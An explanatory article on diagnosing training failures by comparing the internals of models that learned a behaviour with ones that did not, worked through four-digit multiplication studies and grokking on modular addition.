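# Diagnosing training failures by comparing the internals of successful and failed models

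## Comparing a model that learned a behaviour with one that did not

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training can go wrong when the network fails to learn a skill its developers wanted or picks up a habit they did not want. The network's outputs show the failure but seldom its cause. Researchers can look for the cause through a *paired comparison*, in which they compare the network's internal workings with those of a similar network that turned out differently. They aim to find the *missing mechanism*, an internal computation that produces the behaviour in one network and is absent, unused or suppressed in the other.

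Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two very small networks of the same size and layout on the same 80,800 problems, each multiplying two four-digit numbers. The only difference was that one network at first saw worked steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time. That network got every problem in the test set right, while the other got about 1% right and did not improve with longer training.

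The failing network cannot have been too small or trained on too few problems, because a network of the same size mastered the task with the same number of problems. The cause must therefore lie in how the failing network learned. Bai and colleagues traced the failure to a running total that the successful network computes and the failing one does not. When they added a training signal that rewarded computing this total, the same small design reached 99% accuracy without any worked steps.

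### What is inside a network

A network passes numbers through a series of *layers*. Its *weights* are the numbers it learns during training, which then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A "model" is a network together with its weights.

Most of the models that researchers compare are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes the stream as the sum of the numbers that represent the input and whatever each layer has added so far. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information from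 one token's position to another, and a *multi-layer perceptron* transforms the information at each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one head's contribution, or replace it with the same head's contribution from a different run (*activation patching*), and measure how the output changes.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. The *random seed* is the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Developers usually first train a language model on a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as conversations with a helpful assistant.

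*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Choosing the parts is hard because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

A *probe* is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it.

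A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A dictionary entry, or *latent*, often represents a concept that people recognise, so latents are better units of comparison than neurons.

*Steering* changes the activations from *h* to *h* + *αv* while the model runs, where *v* is a chosen vector and *α* sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations over prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. If adding *v* changes the behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on it.

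### Kinds of pair

How much a comparison can explain depends on what the pair holds fixed.

| Pair | Held fixed | What differs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different seeds | Architecture, data, training method | Chance | Two runs may reach the same behaviour by different routes |
| Different recipes | Task, usually architecture | Training method | The method may leave traces that have nothing to do with the behaviour |
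| Before and after training | Architecture, starting weights | The added training | Fine-tuning changes many things at once |
| Matched good and bad data | Starting model, method, topic and format of the data | Quality of the answers in the data | Exact matching is difficult |

Seed pairs make the cleanest comparison because the two models differ only in their random seed. They can also show when the outcome was settled. In what Barez and colleagues call a forked run, researchers train several copies of a model from one saved state and vary a single factor, such as the order of the data. If copies forked early end up different from each other and copies forked late end up alike, the outcome was settled between the two forks.

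The multiplication networks are a recipe pair, and they show the weakness of comparing such pairs. Training on worked steps may change a network in many ways, and every change would appear in the comparison, whether or not multiplication depends on it.

An *ancestor comparison* compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Fine-tuning usually involves far less computation than the original training, so there may be few changes to examine. But they will include everything else the new data taught as well as the behaviour of interest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on wrong answers to medical questions and it turns hostile. The hostile model will also differ from its ancestor in its medical vocabulary and answering style. A *sibling comparison* removes many of these unrelated differences. The developer fine-tunes a second copy of the same starting model on correct answers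 to the same questions, then compares the two fine-tuned copies, so any changes they share cancel out.

*Model diffing* is the study of how one model's internals differ from another's. Hubinger (2019) gave an early public account of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah, an interpretability researcher, led OpenAI's Clarity team at the time. The team wanted a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changed during training. Olah later moved to Anthropic, whose interpretability team took up the idea. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), including Olah, trace the problem to the Clarity team in 2018. They note that programmers review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", the list of lines that changed, and suggest that safety reviewers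 might likewise concentrate on how a new model differs from one already in use. They tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models, and stressed that the results were preliminary.

Model diffing is appealing partly because a reviewer need not know in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) make this argument in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and extend the method to pairs of models with different architectures. Model diffing is less exact than a software diff, which lists every changed line. Fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every weight in a model, and the changes a researcher sees depend on the tool that sorts them into concepts.

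### Three meanings of "missing"

Suppose toast burns in three kitchens and nobody hears an alarm. The first kitchen has no smoke alarm. In the second, a detector senses the smoke but isn't wired to the siren. In the third, the alarm is complete, but someone has muffled it with a towel. A person in the next room couldn't tell the three apart, yet each needs a different repair.

Networks fail in the same three ways. One is that the computation never forms, as in the failing multiplication network. Bai and colleagues could read the running total accurately from the successful network's activations, but not from the failing network's.

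A computation can also exist without being put to use. Reasoning models are language models with extra training in working through problems at length, and they often backtrack, which means dropping one line of attack and trying another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports an odd asymmetry here. A steering vector computed from the *base* model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model seems to hold the relevant direction, then, but nothing later in its computation turns that direction into backtracking. (The paper adds that the direction may really stand for something more abstract, which the two models use differently.)

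The remaining possibility is that the failed model has the capability but suppresses it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top that made a capability appear lost. A few steps of further training on a task that needed the capability restored it. Further training can also remove a wrapper that developers added for safety, even when the new task seems unrelated.

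Outputs alone cannot show whether a capability never formed, went unused or was suppressed. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) collected 300 ordinary responses from three language models and found no instances of a particular type of solution, although the models could reproduce such solutions under targeted prompting. The capability had therefore formed, but only evidence from inside the models could settle whether it was unused or suppressed. Fast relearning, as in the work of Jain and colleagues, is better evidence, but it needs a control that measures how quickly a model that never had the capability learns it, because some skills are easy to learn.

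### Four tests of a diagnosis

A diagnosis claims that some mechanism produces the behaviour in one model, and that the other model behaves differently for want of it. Four tests bear on that claim:

- *Presence*: the mechanism is present in the model with the behaviour and absent from the model without it.
- *Removal*: taking the mechanism out of the model with the behaviour destroys the behaviour.
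- *Repair*: supplying the mechanism to the model without the behaviour creates the behaviour.
- *Recurrence*: the same finding turns up in further pairs.

Many comparisons show only that some internal feature is present in one model and absent from the other. This is a correlation, and weak evidence of a cause, because two networks differ internally in thousands of ways and, with only two models, every difference matches the difference in behaviour, including the irrelevant ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether a model will refuse. An earlier layer might be computing something else that drives both those activations and the refusal. Observation alone can't show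 whether the activations cause the refusal, so researchers need to change them and see whether the output changes.

A second problem with the presence test is that "absent" often means "my tool did not find it". Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model and not in the original. This difference does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original has nothing like it. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated concept from a new one, so an apparent absence is best treated as a hypothesis.

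In the removal test, researchers overwrite the mechanism's activations with neutral values, such as zeros or an average, and check whether the behaviour disappears. The test needs controls because damage to almost any large part of a network will hurt its performance. Removing a random part of similar size should harm the behaviour less, and removing the mechanism should leave unrelated abilities intact.

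The result of a repair test fits on a simple scale:

recovery = (score after repair − score without the behaviour) / (score with the behaviour − score without it)

The ratio measures how much of the gap between the two models a repair closes, where 0 means the repair did nothing and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Barez and colleagues give a ratio of this form for patches between two inputs, and it also applies to a pair of models. For the multiplication networks, the ratio is (99 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 0.99. It becomes unstable when the two models behave almost alike, because the denominator is then close to zero.

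*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a patch can still score highly by producing the right output through a route that the network never uses. For example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first varies with the input but feeds nothing downstream. The second feeds the output but normally stays constant. The third varies with the input and feeds the output. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two, copies half of the change in the first number into the second. This changes the output, and the researcher credits a mechanism that plays no part in the ordinary computation.

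The material supplied to the failed model can also contain some of the behaviour being tested. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes steering vectors that induce particular reasoning behaviours in a base model. The researchers optimised those vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's own next tokens. The more researchers optimise a vector, the harder it is to tell how much of the behaviour was already in the base model and how much the vector added.

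Removal and repair tests can disagree because they measure different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simple mathematical model of a network. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between two inputs, the effect of removing it depends on how active it is on one of them, and neither quantity limits the other. When the tests disagree, the reason is usually redundancy. If three components can each trigger a behaviour alone, patching any one of them will create the behaviour, but deleting only one will not remove it. Redundancy is common in real networks. According to Barez and colleagues, a proposed mechanism typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely compact, necessary and sufficient at once. A diagnosis that passes the repair test but fails the removal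 test may therefore be incomplete rather than wrong.

A mechanism that passes the other tests in one pair of models could still be a quirk of one seed, and an explanation that holds at one point in training can fail at another. Researchers can guard against both problems by checking whether the same computation recurs in other pairs and at other points in training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A researcher who looks for the same attention head in every pair may therefore report a failure to replicate when a different head performs the same computation.

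## Four-digit multiplication: two training methods, one success

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which one way of training a transformer works and another fails. They chose multiplying two four-digit numbers, using a network with two layers of four attention heads each, small enough for a researcher to inspect every head. They trained one network with each method, both from random weights, and held back 1,000 problems for testing.

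Both networks read and write numbers with the units digit first, so 408 becomes 8 0 4. A transformer produces its answer one token at a time, and this order lets it start with the digit that depends on the fewest input digits.

### Worked steps that disappear

The successful network learned by *implicit chain of thought*. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) explains that these steps show the model a route to the answer during training and serve as scratch paper afterwards. Its method gradually removes the steps as training proceeds, so the model learns from them but eventually answers without writing them out.

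For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The model writes each number with the units digit first, so it initially learns to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer, "8 0 4". The researchers then delete the steps one symbol at a time from the left, training the model further after each deletion, until none remain. Bai and colleagues also included the running total after each new partial product, and they deleted eight tokens after every pass through the data.

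The procedure is sensitive to small changes. When Deng and colleagues deleted steps from the right instead of the left, accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that the last steps are harder to internalize because those steps depend on all the earlier ones. Two of their runs on nine-digit problems differed only in the random seed, yet one network solved the task and the other failed.

The successful method needed 13 passes through the data to train Bai and colleagues' small network. The comparison network, which saw only questions and answers, still got only about 1% of answers right after 60 passes. It wasn't guessing, since it got about 81% of individual digits right, or all but one or two digits in each eight-digit answer. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, with 1% of answers and 80% of digits correct.

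### The running sum

To see what the failing network lacks, it helps to do the multiplication by hand. Number the positions from the right, starting at 0 for the units. Write the digits of one number as *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and those of the other as *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. The *running sum* at position *k* is

running sum at *k* = (sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from position *k* − 1

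The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit for that position, and whatever stands in front of it is the carry to the next. For 12 × 34:

| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (units) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 (tens) | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

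The digits, read from the bottom up, give 408. The running sum of 10 does not appear in the worked steps, which contain only 48, 360 and 408, so a network that computes it has done more than memorise a number from its training text.

With four-digit numbers, the middle positions of the answer become hard to compute. Position 3 takes four digit products plus a carry that depends on six others, and for 9999 × 9999 its running sum is 350. Researchers call this a *long-range dependency*, because one output token depends on many scattered input tokens. The outer positions are much easier, since the units digit needs only one product and the leading digits of the two inputs usually give a good estimate of the answer's leading digit.

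### What differs inside the two networks

Bai and colleagues began with a test that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. They took a problem, replaced one input digit with a random one, and measured the change in the network's *logit* for each answer digit, the raw score that determines its output. They repeated this on 1,000 problems for every combination of input digit and output digit. In multiplication, an input digit at position *i* can affect only the answer digits from position *i* upwards, and it should have the most effect at the positions where its own products are added.

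The successful network showed this pattern. In the failed network, the low input digits did not influence the middle digits of the answer as they should have. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the input and observed how the output changed. But a network that gets the middle digits wrong was very unlikely to pass this test, so the result mostly shows where the failure is.

The probes go further. For each position from 2 to 6, the researchers took the activations *h* at the moment when the network was about to write that digit, and looked for a single vector *w* such that

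*w* · *h* ≈ running sum

They chose *w* to minimise the squared error and then measured how far off the predictions were on average. They took *h* from the second layer, after its attention heads and before its multi-layer perceptron. This is a sensible place to look because only attention moves information between positions, so every digit the network uses for this output must have arrived by then.

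The probe's errors were much smaller for the successful network. A network that encoded only the correct final digit would not give this result, since a final digit of 0 is compatible with running sums of 10, 150 and 350. As with any probe, the result doesn't show whether the network uses the running sum.

The two-layer network's attention patterns suggest that it collects the ten products of digit pairs over time. Each first-layer head reads mainly from one digit of each number and stores the result at the current position. Second-layer heads retrieve these results later, when the network writes the answer. Bai and colleagues call this caching and retrieving.

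The hundreds digit depends on the products *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, plus a carry determined mainly by *a*₁*b*₀ and *a*₀*b*₁. While the network processes *b*₀, first-layer heads read *a*₂ and *b*₀. At *b*₂, one head reads *a*₁ and *b*₁ while another reads *a*₀ and *b*₂. The network reads the two pairs for the carry when it processes the units digit of its own answer. By the time it writes the hundreds digit, it has stored all the important information, and second-layer heads read from exactly these positions.

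The first-layer heads store a weighted sum of two digits' vectors, so calling it a "product" is slightly loose. If a head gives a share *α* of its attention to one digit and the rest to another, its output is roughly *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, where *A* and *B* are vectors representing the two digits. This sum contains both factors, but a later non-linear part of the network, presumably a multi-layer perceptron, still has to multiply them.

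Attention patterns also show only where a head reads, and Bai and colleagues did not overwrite a stored pair to see whether the answer changed. The task can also be done without this kind of storage. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes a 12-layer network whose training gave it no incentive to compute anything at one token for use at later ones. It still solved essentially all four-digit problems, but on five-digit problems it fell 53 percentage points behind a normally trained network. A two-layer network may therefore need caching at four digits, while a deeper one may need it only for longer numbers.

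The last internal difference is in how the networks represent single digits. In the successful network, a few waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 describe the representations of the digits 0 to 9 well. Researchers had already found this type of Fourier code in networks trained on modular addition. When Bai and colleagues plotted the final activations in three dimensions, the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits another, and the two pentagons formed the ends of a prism. The same plot for the failing network showed no obvious pattern.

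This is the weakest of the comparisons. The waves and a constant explained a median of 84% of the variation in the successful network's input vectors for digits, and 99% in its final activations. But fitting six terms to ten random numbers would explain about 56% of the variation on average. Bai and colleagues report these scores only for the successful network, so the only evidence that the failing one differs is a picture. A tidy digit code could also be a result of learning multiplication rather than a cause of it.

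During training, the failing network learned positions 0, 1 and 7 almost at once and position 2 some time later, but it never learned positions 3 to 6. After it learned position 2, these middle digits were the only remaining source of error, so they alone drove changes to the weights, but their error stopped falling. The 12-layer network did the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had settled in a *local optimum*, a state that no small change to the weights improves, before the network had found the long-range connections it needed.

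### The repair

If the running sum is what the failing network lacks, then training it to compute the running sum should fix it. Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer design and the plain question-and-answer data and changed only the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

A small linear read-out on each of two attention heads in the second layer produces the predictions. The average is over both heads and all eight answer positions, and *λ* weights the extra term. On its way to 99%, the network learned the outer digits first, as before, but then learned the rest from the outside in, finishing with position 5.

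So question-and-answer data are enough for the task, and the obstacle was in the training signal. It is less clear which part of the new signal made the repair succeed. The extra term adds eight target numbers per problem, and the last digit of each is the answer digit. It also gives partial credit. If the true running sum is 150, a prediction of 149 gets only a small penalty, whereas the ordinary loss does not depend on how close a wrong digit is to the right one. Another intermediate target, such as the digit products without the carry, might have worked just as well, but Bai and colleagues report no such control.

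The repaired network reads digit pairs in its first layer in much the same way as the network trained with disappearing steps. But one head in its second layer reads all the digits needed for the current position at once, and the other network has no equivalent head. The running sum therefore describes what the two networks share better than any particular arrangement of heads does.

Against the four tests, this diagnosis has good evidence of presence and a successful repair, but no removal test. The researchers report no repeat runs with other seeds. The usual caution about recipe pairs also applies, because only one of the networks was trained on worked steps.

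### Ordinary training sometimes works

Bai and colleagues also make the broader claim that standard training does not encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies, but the evidence is mixed. They cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit problems by ordinary fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that size does not help, but 95% is a very different outcome from 1%. Deng and colleagues list smaller models from the same family at 80% (100 million parameters) and 90% (500 million), all without worked steps. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, and it got 29% right after training on 808,000 question-and-answer problems, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used.

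Small networks can do better still if the numbers in the training data are formatted well. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 problems whose numbers had one to five digits. With the plainest format, it got 8% of the four-digit problems right. Padding all numbers with zeros to the same length raised this to 73%, and writing the product with its units digit first raised it to 28% when used alone. With both changes, the network got 100% right. The training used no worked steps or extra loss.

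Bai and colleagues already trained their network on fixed-length numbers with the units digit first, so it can't have failed for lack of those two changes. The mixture of easy and hard problems is a more likely explanation. Shen and colleagues drew the length of each number evenly from one to five digits, so only about 12,000 of their problems multiplied two four-digit numbers. Their network still learned to solve such problems, while the other network failed with 80,800 examples. But Shen and colleagues' network was also deeper and trained for longer, with 300 passes through the data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

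In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the ingredients separately on five-digit problems. Their one-layer network got no answers right, and its errors followed a familiar pattern. The units digit was always correct, the leading digit was correct 91% of the time, and accuracy on the middle digits was close to the 10% expected from guessing. They attributed the failure to successive carries and a lack of room for intermediate results, and Bai and colleagues later reached a similar diagnosis. Qiu, Li and colleagues then tried three remedies: more layers, reversed answers, and a larger share of easy problems in which the second number has at most one nonzero digit.

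| Study | Problems scored | Training setup, without worked steps | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | four-digit | Reversed digits, fixed length | 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | four-digit | Same, plus the running-sum loss | 99% |
| Shen and colleagues | four-digit | Mixed lengths | 8% |
| Shen and colleagues | four-digit | Mixed lengths, padding, reversed answers | 100% |
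| Qiu and colleagues | five-digit | More layers, reversed answers | 8.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues | five-digit | More layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | five-digit | All three remedies | 99.9% |

The easy problems seem to matter a great deal, possibly because they are also steps in harder problems. For example, 12 × 30 is one of the worked steps for 12 × 34, so a network that trains on many easy problems gets practice in the intermediate results, even though nobody labels them as steps.

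*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.9% for more layers and reversed answers alone, where the 2024 paper reported 8.7%. It also reports 79.1% for more layers without reversal. The 2024 paper has the same 79.1% and 99.9% for 12-layer networks, in a comparison of depths that appears to have included the extra easy problems. My best guess is that the 2026 table fails to list the easy problems as part of the training, but I couldn't confirm this from the papers, so the importance of easy problems is less certain.

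### Is the long range in the problem or in the layout?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis on more basic grounds. Children learn long multiplication as a series of small steps, each involving two digits and a carry, and no step needs digits that are far apart on the page. Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a line of digits and giving it to a transformer. Wei calls such a dependency a mirage if another combination of layout and architecture removes it, has a simpler rule and generalises better.

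Wei's own combination uses binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so products for the same position in the answer end up in the same cell of the first column. Each cell of that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. Each update involves only neighbouring cells. For 5 × 7, the first column contains 35 in binary after six steps.

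A *cellular automaton* is a grid whose cells all update by the same local rule. Wei trained a 321-parameter network to act as that rule. Each training example paired an intermediate state of the grid with the correct next state. The network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and was exact at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Each length above 16 bits was tested on 50 random pairs. Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

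This result is impressive, but Wei's experiment differs from that of Bai and colleagues in at least three ways. Wei's grid starts with every digit product already computed, so the network only has to add them up. The automaton can repeat its rule as many times as necessary, and took 4,106 steps on the longest numbers, while Bai and colleagues' transformer has two layers for each digit it writes. Finally, Wei's network learns from the correct result of every step, which is closer to training with worked steps or the running-sum loss than to the training method that failed.

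Wei also ran transformers on the same grid with the same step-by-step training. They predicted single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to grids larger than those in training. The same happened with Mamba, an architecture that processes its input in sequence. Wei takes this as evidence that layout and architecture only work when they match each other. A better layout alone did not fix the transformer, and the experiment doesn't show whether layout caused the original failure.

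The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because much of the disagreement is about how to define long-range dependency. Bai and colleagues describe what a transformer must do when it works on lines of digits, and Wei agrees that the dependency is "genuinely observable" there. In the automaton, too, a high bit of the answer depends on distant bits of the input, but the information travels one cell at a time. Wei reasonably does not count this as long-range dependency, by analogy with sunlight, which takes eight minutes to reach the Earth and so involves no action at a distance.

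Theory gives Wei some support on the remaining practical question, which is about long numbers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies idealised transformers whose heads read only from the highest-scoring position. It proves that the number of written steps they need for multiplication grows at least in proportion to the number of digits, however the network encodes position. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) gives a related bound, of order *B* / log *B* scratch tokens for numbers of *B* bits when the answer comes in words of about log *B* bits, even with an unlimited vocabulary for the scratch work. A fixed number of layers in these models will therefore be too few beyond some length, and repeating a simple rule is a good way round that. These results don't explain a failure at four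 digits, where two layers are known to be enough.

### Changing only the format

A fairer test of the layout argument would keep the transformer and the data the same and change only how the digits are written. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) ran nearly this test in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on a million four-digit problems, without worked steps. With the problems in the usual compact format, leading digit first, the network got 1% right. With a space between neighbouring digits, accuracy rose to 89%, and two further seeds reached 80% and 78%. The compact format had only one run, which is a weakness, but the gap between the formats is far larger than the spread between the spaced seeds.

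The failure looked the same as before. In the compact format, the network never got the middle digits right. With spaces, it learned the outer digits first and the middle two last, and nearly all its remaining errors were off by one.

A space may help because its position has no digit to represent, which leaves it free for calculating the next digit. A transformer predicts each token from the activations at the token before it, so in the compact format, the activations at one digit must both represent that digit and be used to compute the next. Satariyan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not distinguished it from two alternatives, that the extra positions simply allow more computation or that they help the network line up the columns.

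This supports Wei's general point that layout can decide whether a transformer learns to multiply. The long-range dependency remains, though, because the spaced network still has to combine distant digits, and the researchers found the carry inside it. At the space before each answer digit, the activations lie roughly on a ring, and the position around the ring corresponds to the size of the incoming carry.

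They then ran the kind of intervention the earlier study lacked. They took pairs of problems with different carries into position 3 but nearly always the same sum of digit products there, and copied the activations at that one space from one problem into the other. If the network uses the carry stored there, its answer digit should change to match the copied carry. The digit changed this way in 46% of cases when they copied the activations after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth, and 84% after the fifth. Copying from any other position had almost no effect.

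For some positions, the carry took a less direct route. At position 4, it first appeared at the space before the neighbouring, higher digit, and copying the activations at position 4's own space had little effect until late in the network. Matching the digit products also leaves it unclear, as the researchers note, whether the copied activations contain the carry alone or the digit products plus the carry. The second quantity is the running sum of Bai and colleagues. Either way, a transformer that learned multiplication without any worked steps relies on a stored intermediate result of the kind their failing network lacked.

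## Modular addition: several mechanisms for the same success

The multiplication studies examined only a handful of networks, too few to show whether every successful network uses the same mechanism. Modular addition suits this question better because researchers have trained and examined hundreds of networks on it. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count restarts after 12. Researchers usually replace the 12 with a prime number such as 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems.

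### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition problems modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on the test problems. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2022 as *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises much later. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in simpler networks too, after some had suspected it was peculiar to transformers.

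A network that has memorised the training problems can have the same training accuracy as one that has learned to add. Nanda and colleagues described the internal difference between them in detail.

### The trigonometric algorithm

The generalising network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

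The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the usual identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the position of 1 o'clock.

The network then scores every candidate answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*:

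score = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The *frequency* *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The right answer always scores 1, but at any one frequency some wrong answers score nearly as much, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. The main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of these are enough to show the effect for 50 + 71, which is 121, or 8 modulo 113:

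| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 105 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

At frequency 14 the candidates are almost tied. Frequency 35 rules out 0, and frequency 52 pushes 105 well below the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues also ran the removal test that Bai and colleagues' multiplication study lacked. When they deleted the five frequencies from the network's output scores, it did worse than random guessing. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its test loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores was mostly noise.

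### Watching the mechanism form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. Their *restricted loss* is the error when the output keeps only the five frequencies, which measures how well the trigonometric algorithm would do alone. Their *excluded loss* is the error on the training problems after deleting those frequencies, which measures how well the network could do by memorising.

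For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training problems. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, because the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric algorithm on problems it had already memorised. Over the next 4,600 passes, it lost the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly dropped. The mechanism had therefore formed well before it was visible in the test results.

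Only someone who already knows the finished algorithm can use these measures. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 distinct frequencies, so it does not need the list of frequencies from the final network. They could not predict when the jump would come.

### Networks that never generalise

The failed model differed from the successful one in one training setting, *weight decay*. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a network keeps large weights only where they reduce its error enough. Without it, a network of the same design memorised the training problems and never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that it had not begun to form the trigonometric circuit.

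Too little data had the same effect on test accuracy. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the problems still had not generalised after 40,000 passes, while those trained on 60% or more generalised without a memorising phase first.

Nanda and colleagues suggest an explanation that covers both failures. Memorising takes more weight with every extra example, whereas the trigonometric algorithm needs the same weight however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever solution needs less weight, which is memorising when there are few examples. This would also explain why their networks never generalised modulo 53, where there are far fewer problems to memorise, until the researchers made the weight decay five times as strong. Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues (2023) with a sharper version of this account, which correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that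 has generalised goes back to memorising if its training continues on too small a dataset.

This paired comparison is unusually clean because the two networks can share their design and data, but it has no strict repair test. Switching on weight decay makes training succeed without directly supplying the trigonometric circuit, and weight decay affects every weight in the network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking at two of the three strengths that Nanda and colleagues tried, while a different penalty on large weights never did.

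### Other seeds, other circuits

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four more random seeds. All five networks used the trigonometric algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies |
| --- | --- |
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the networks. The seed 1 network improved when the researchers deleted everything but its own four frequencies, so deleting the main network's five frequencies from it should do no harm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces such differences to the start of training. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and their random starting strengths and phases determine which one wins.

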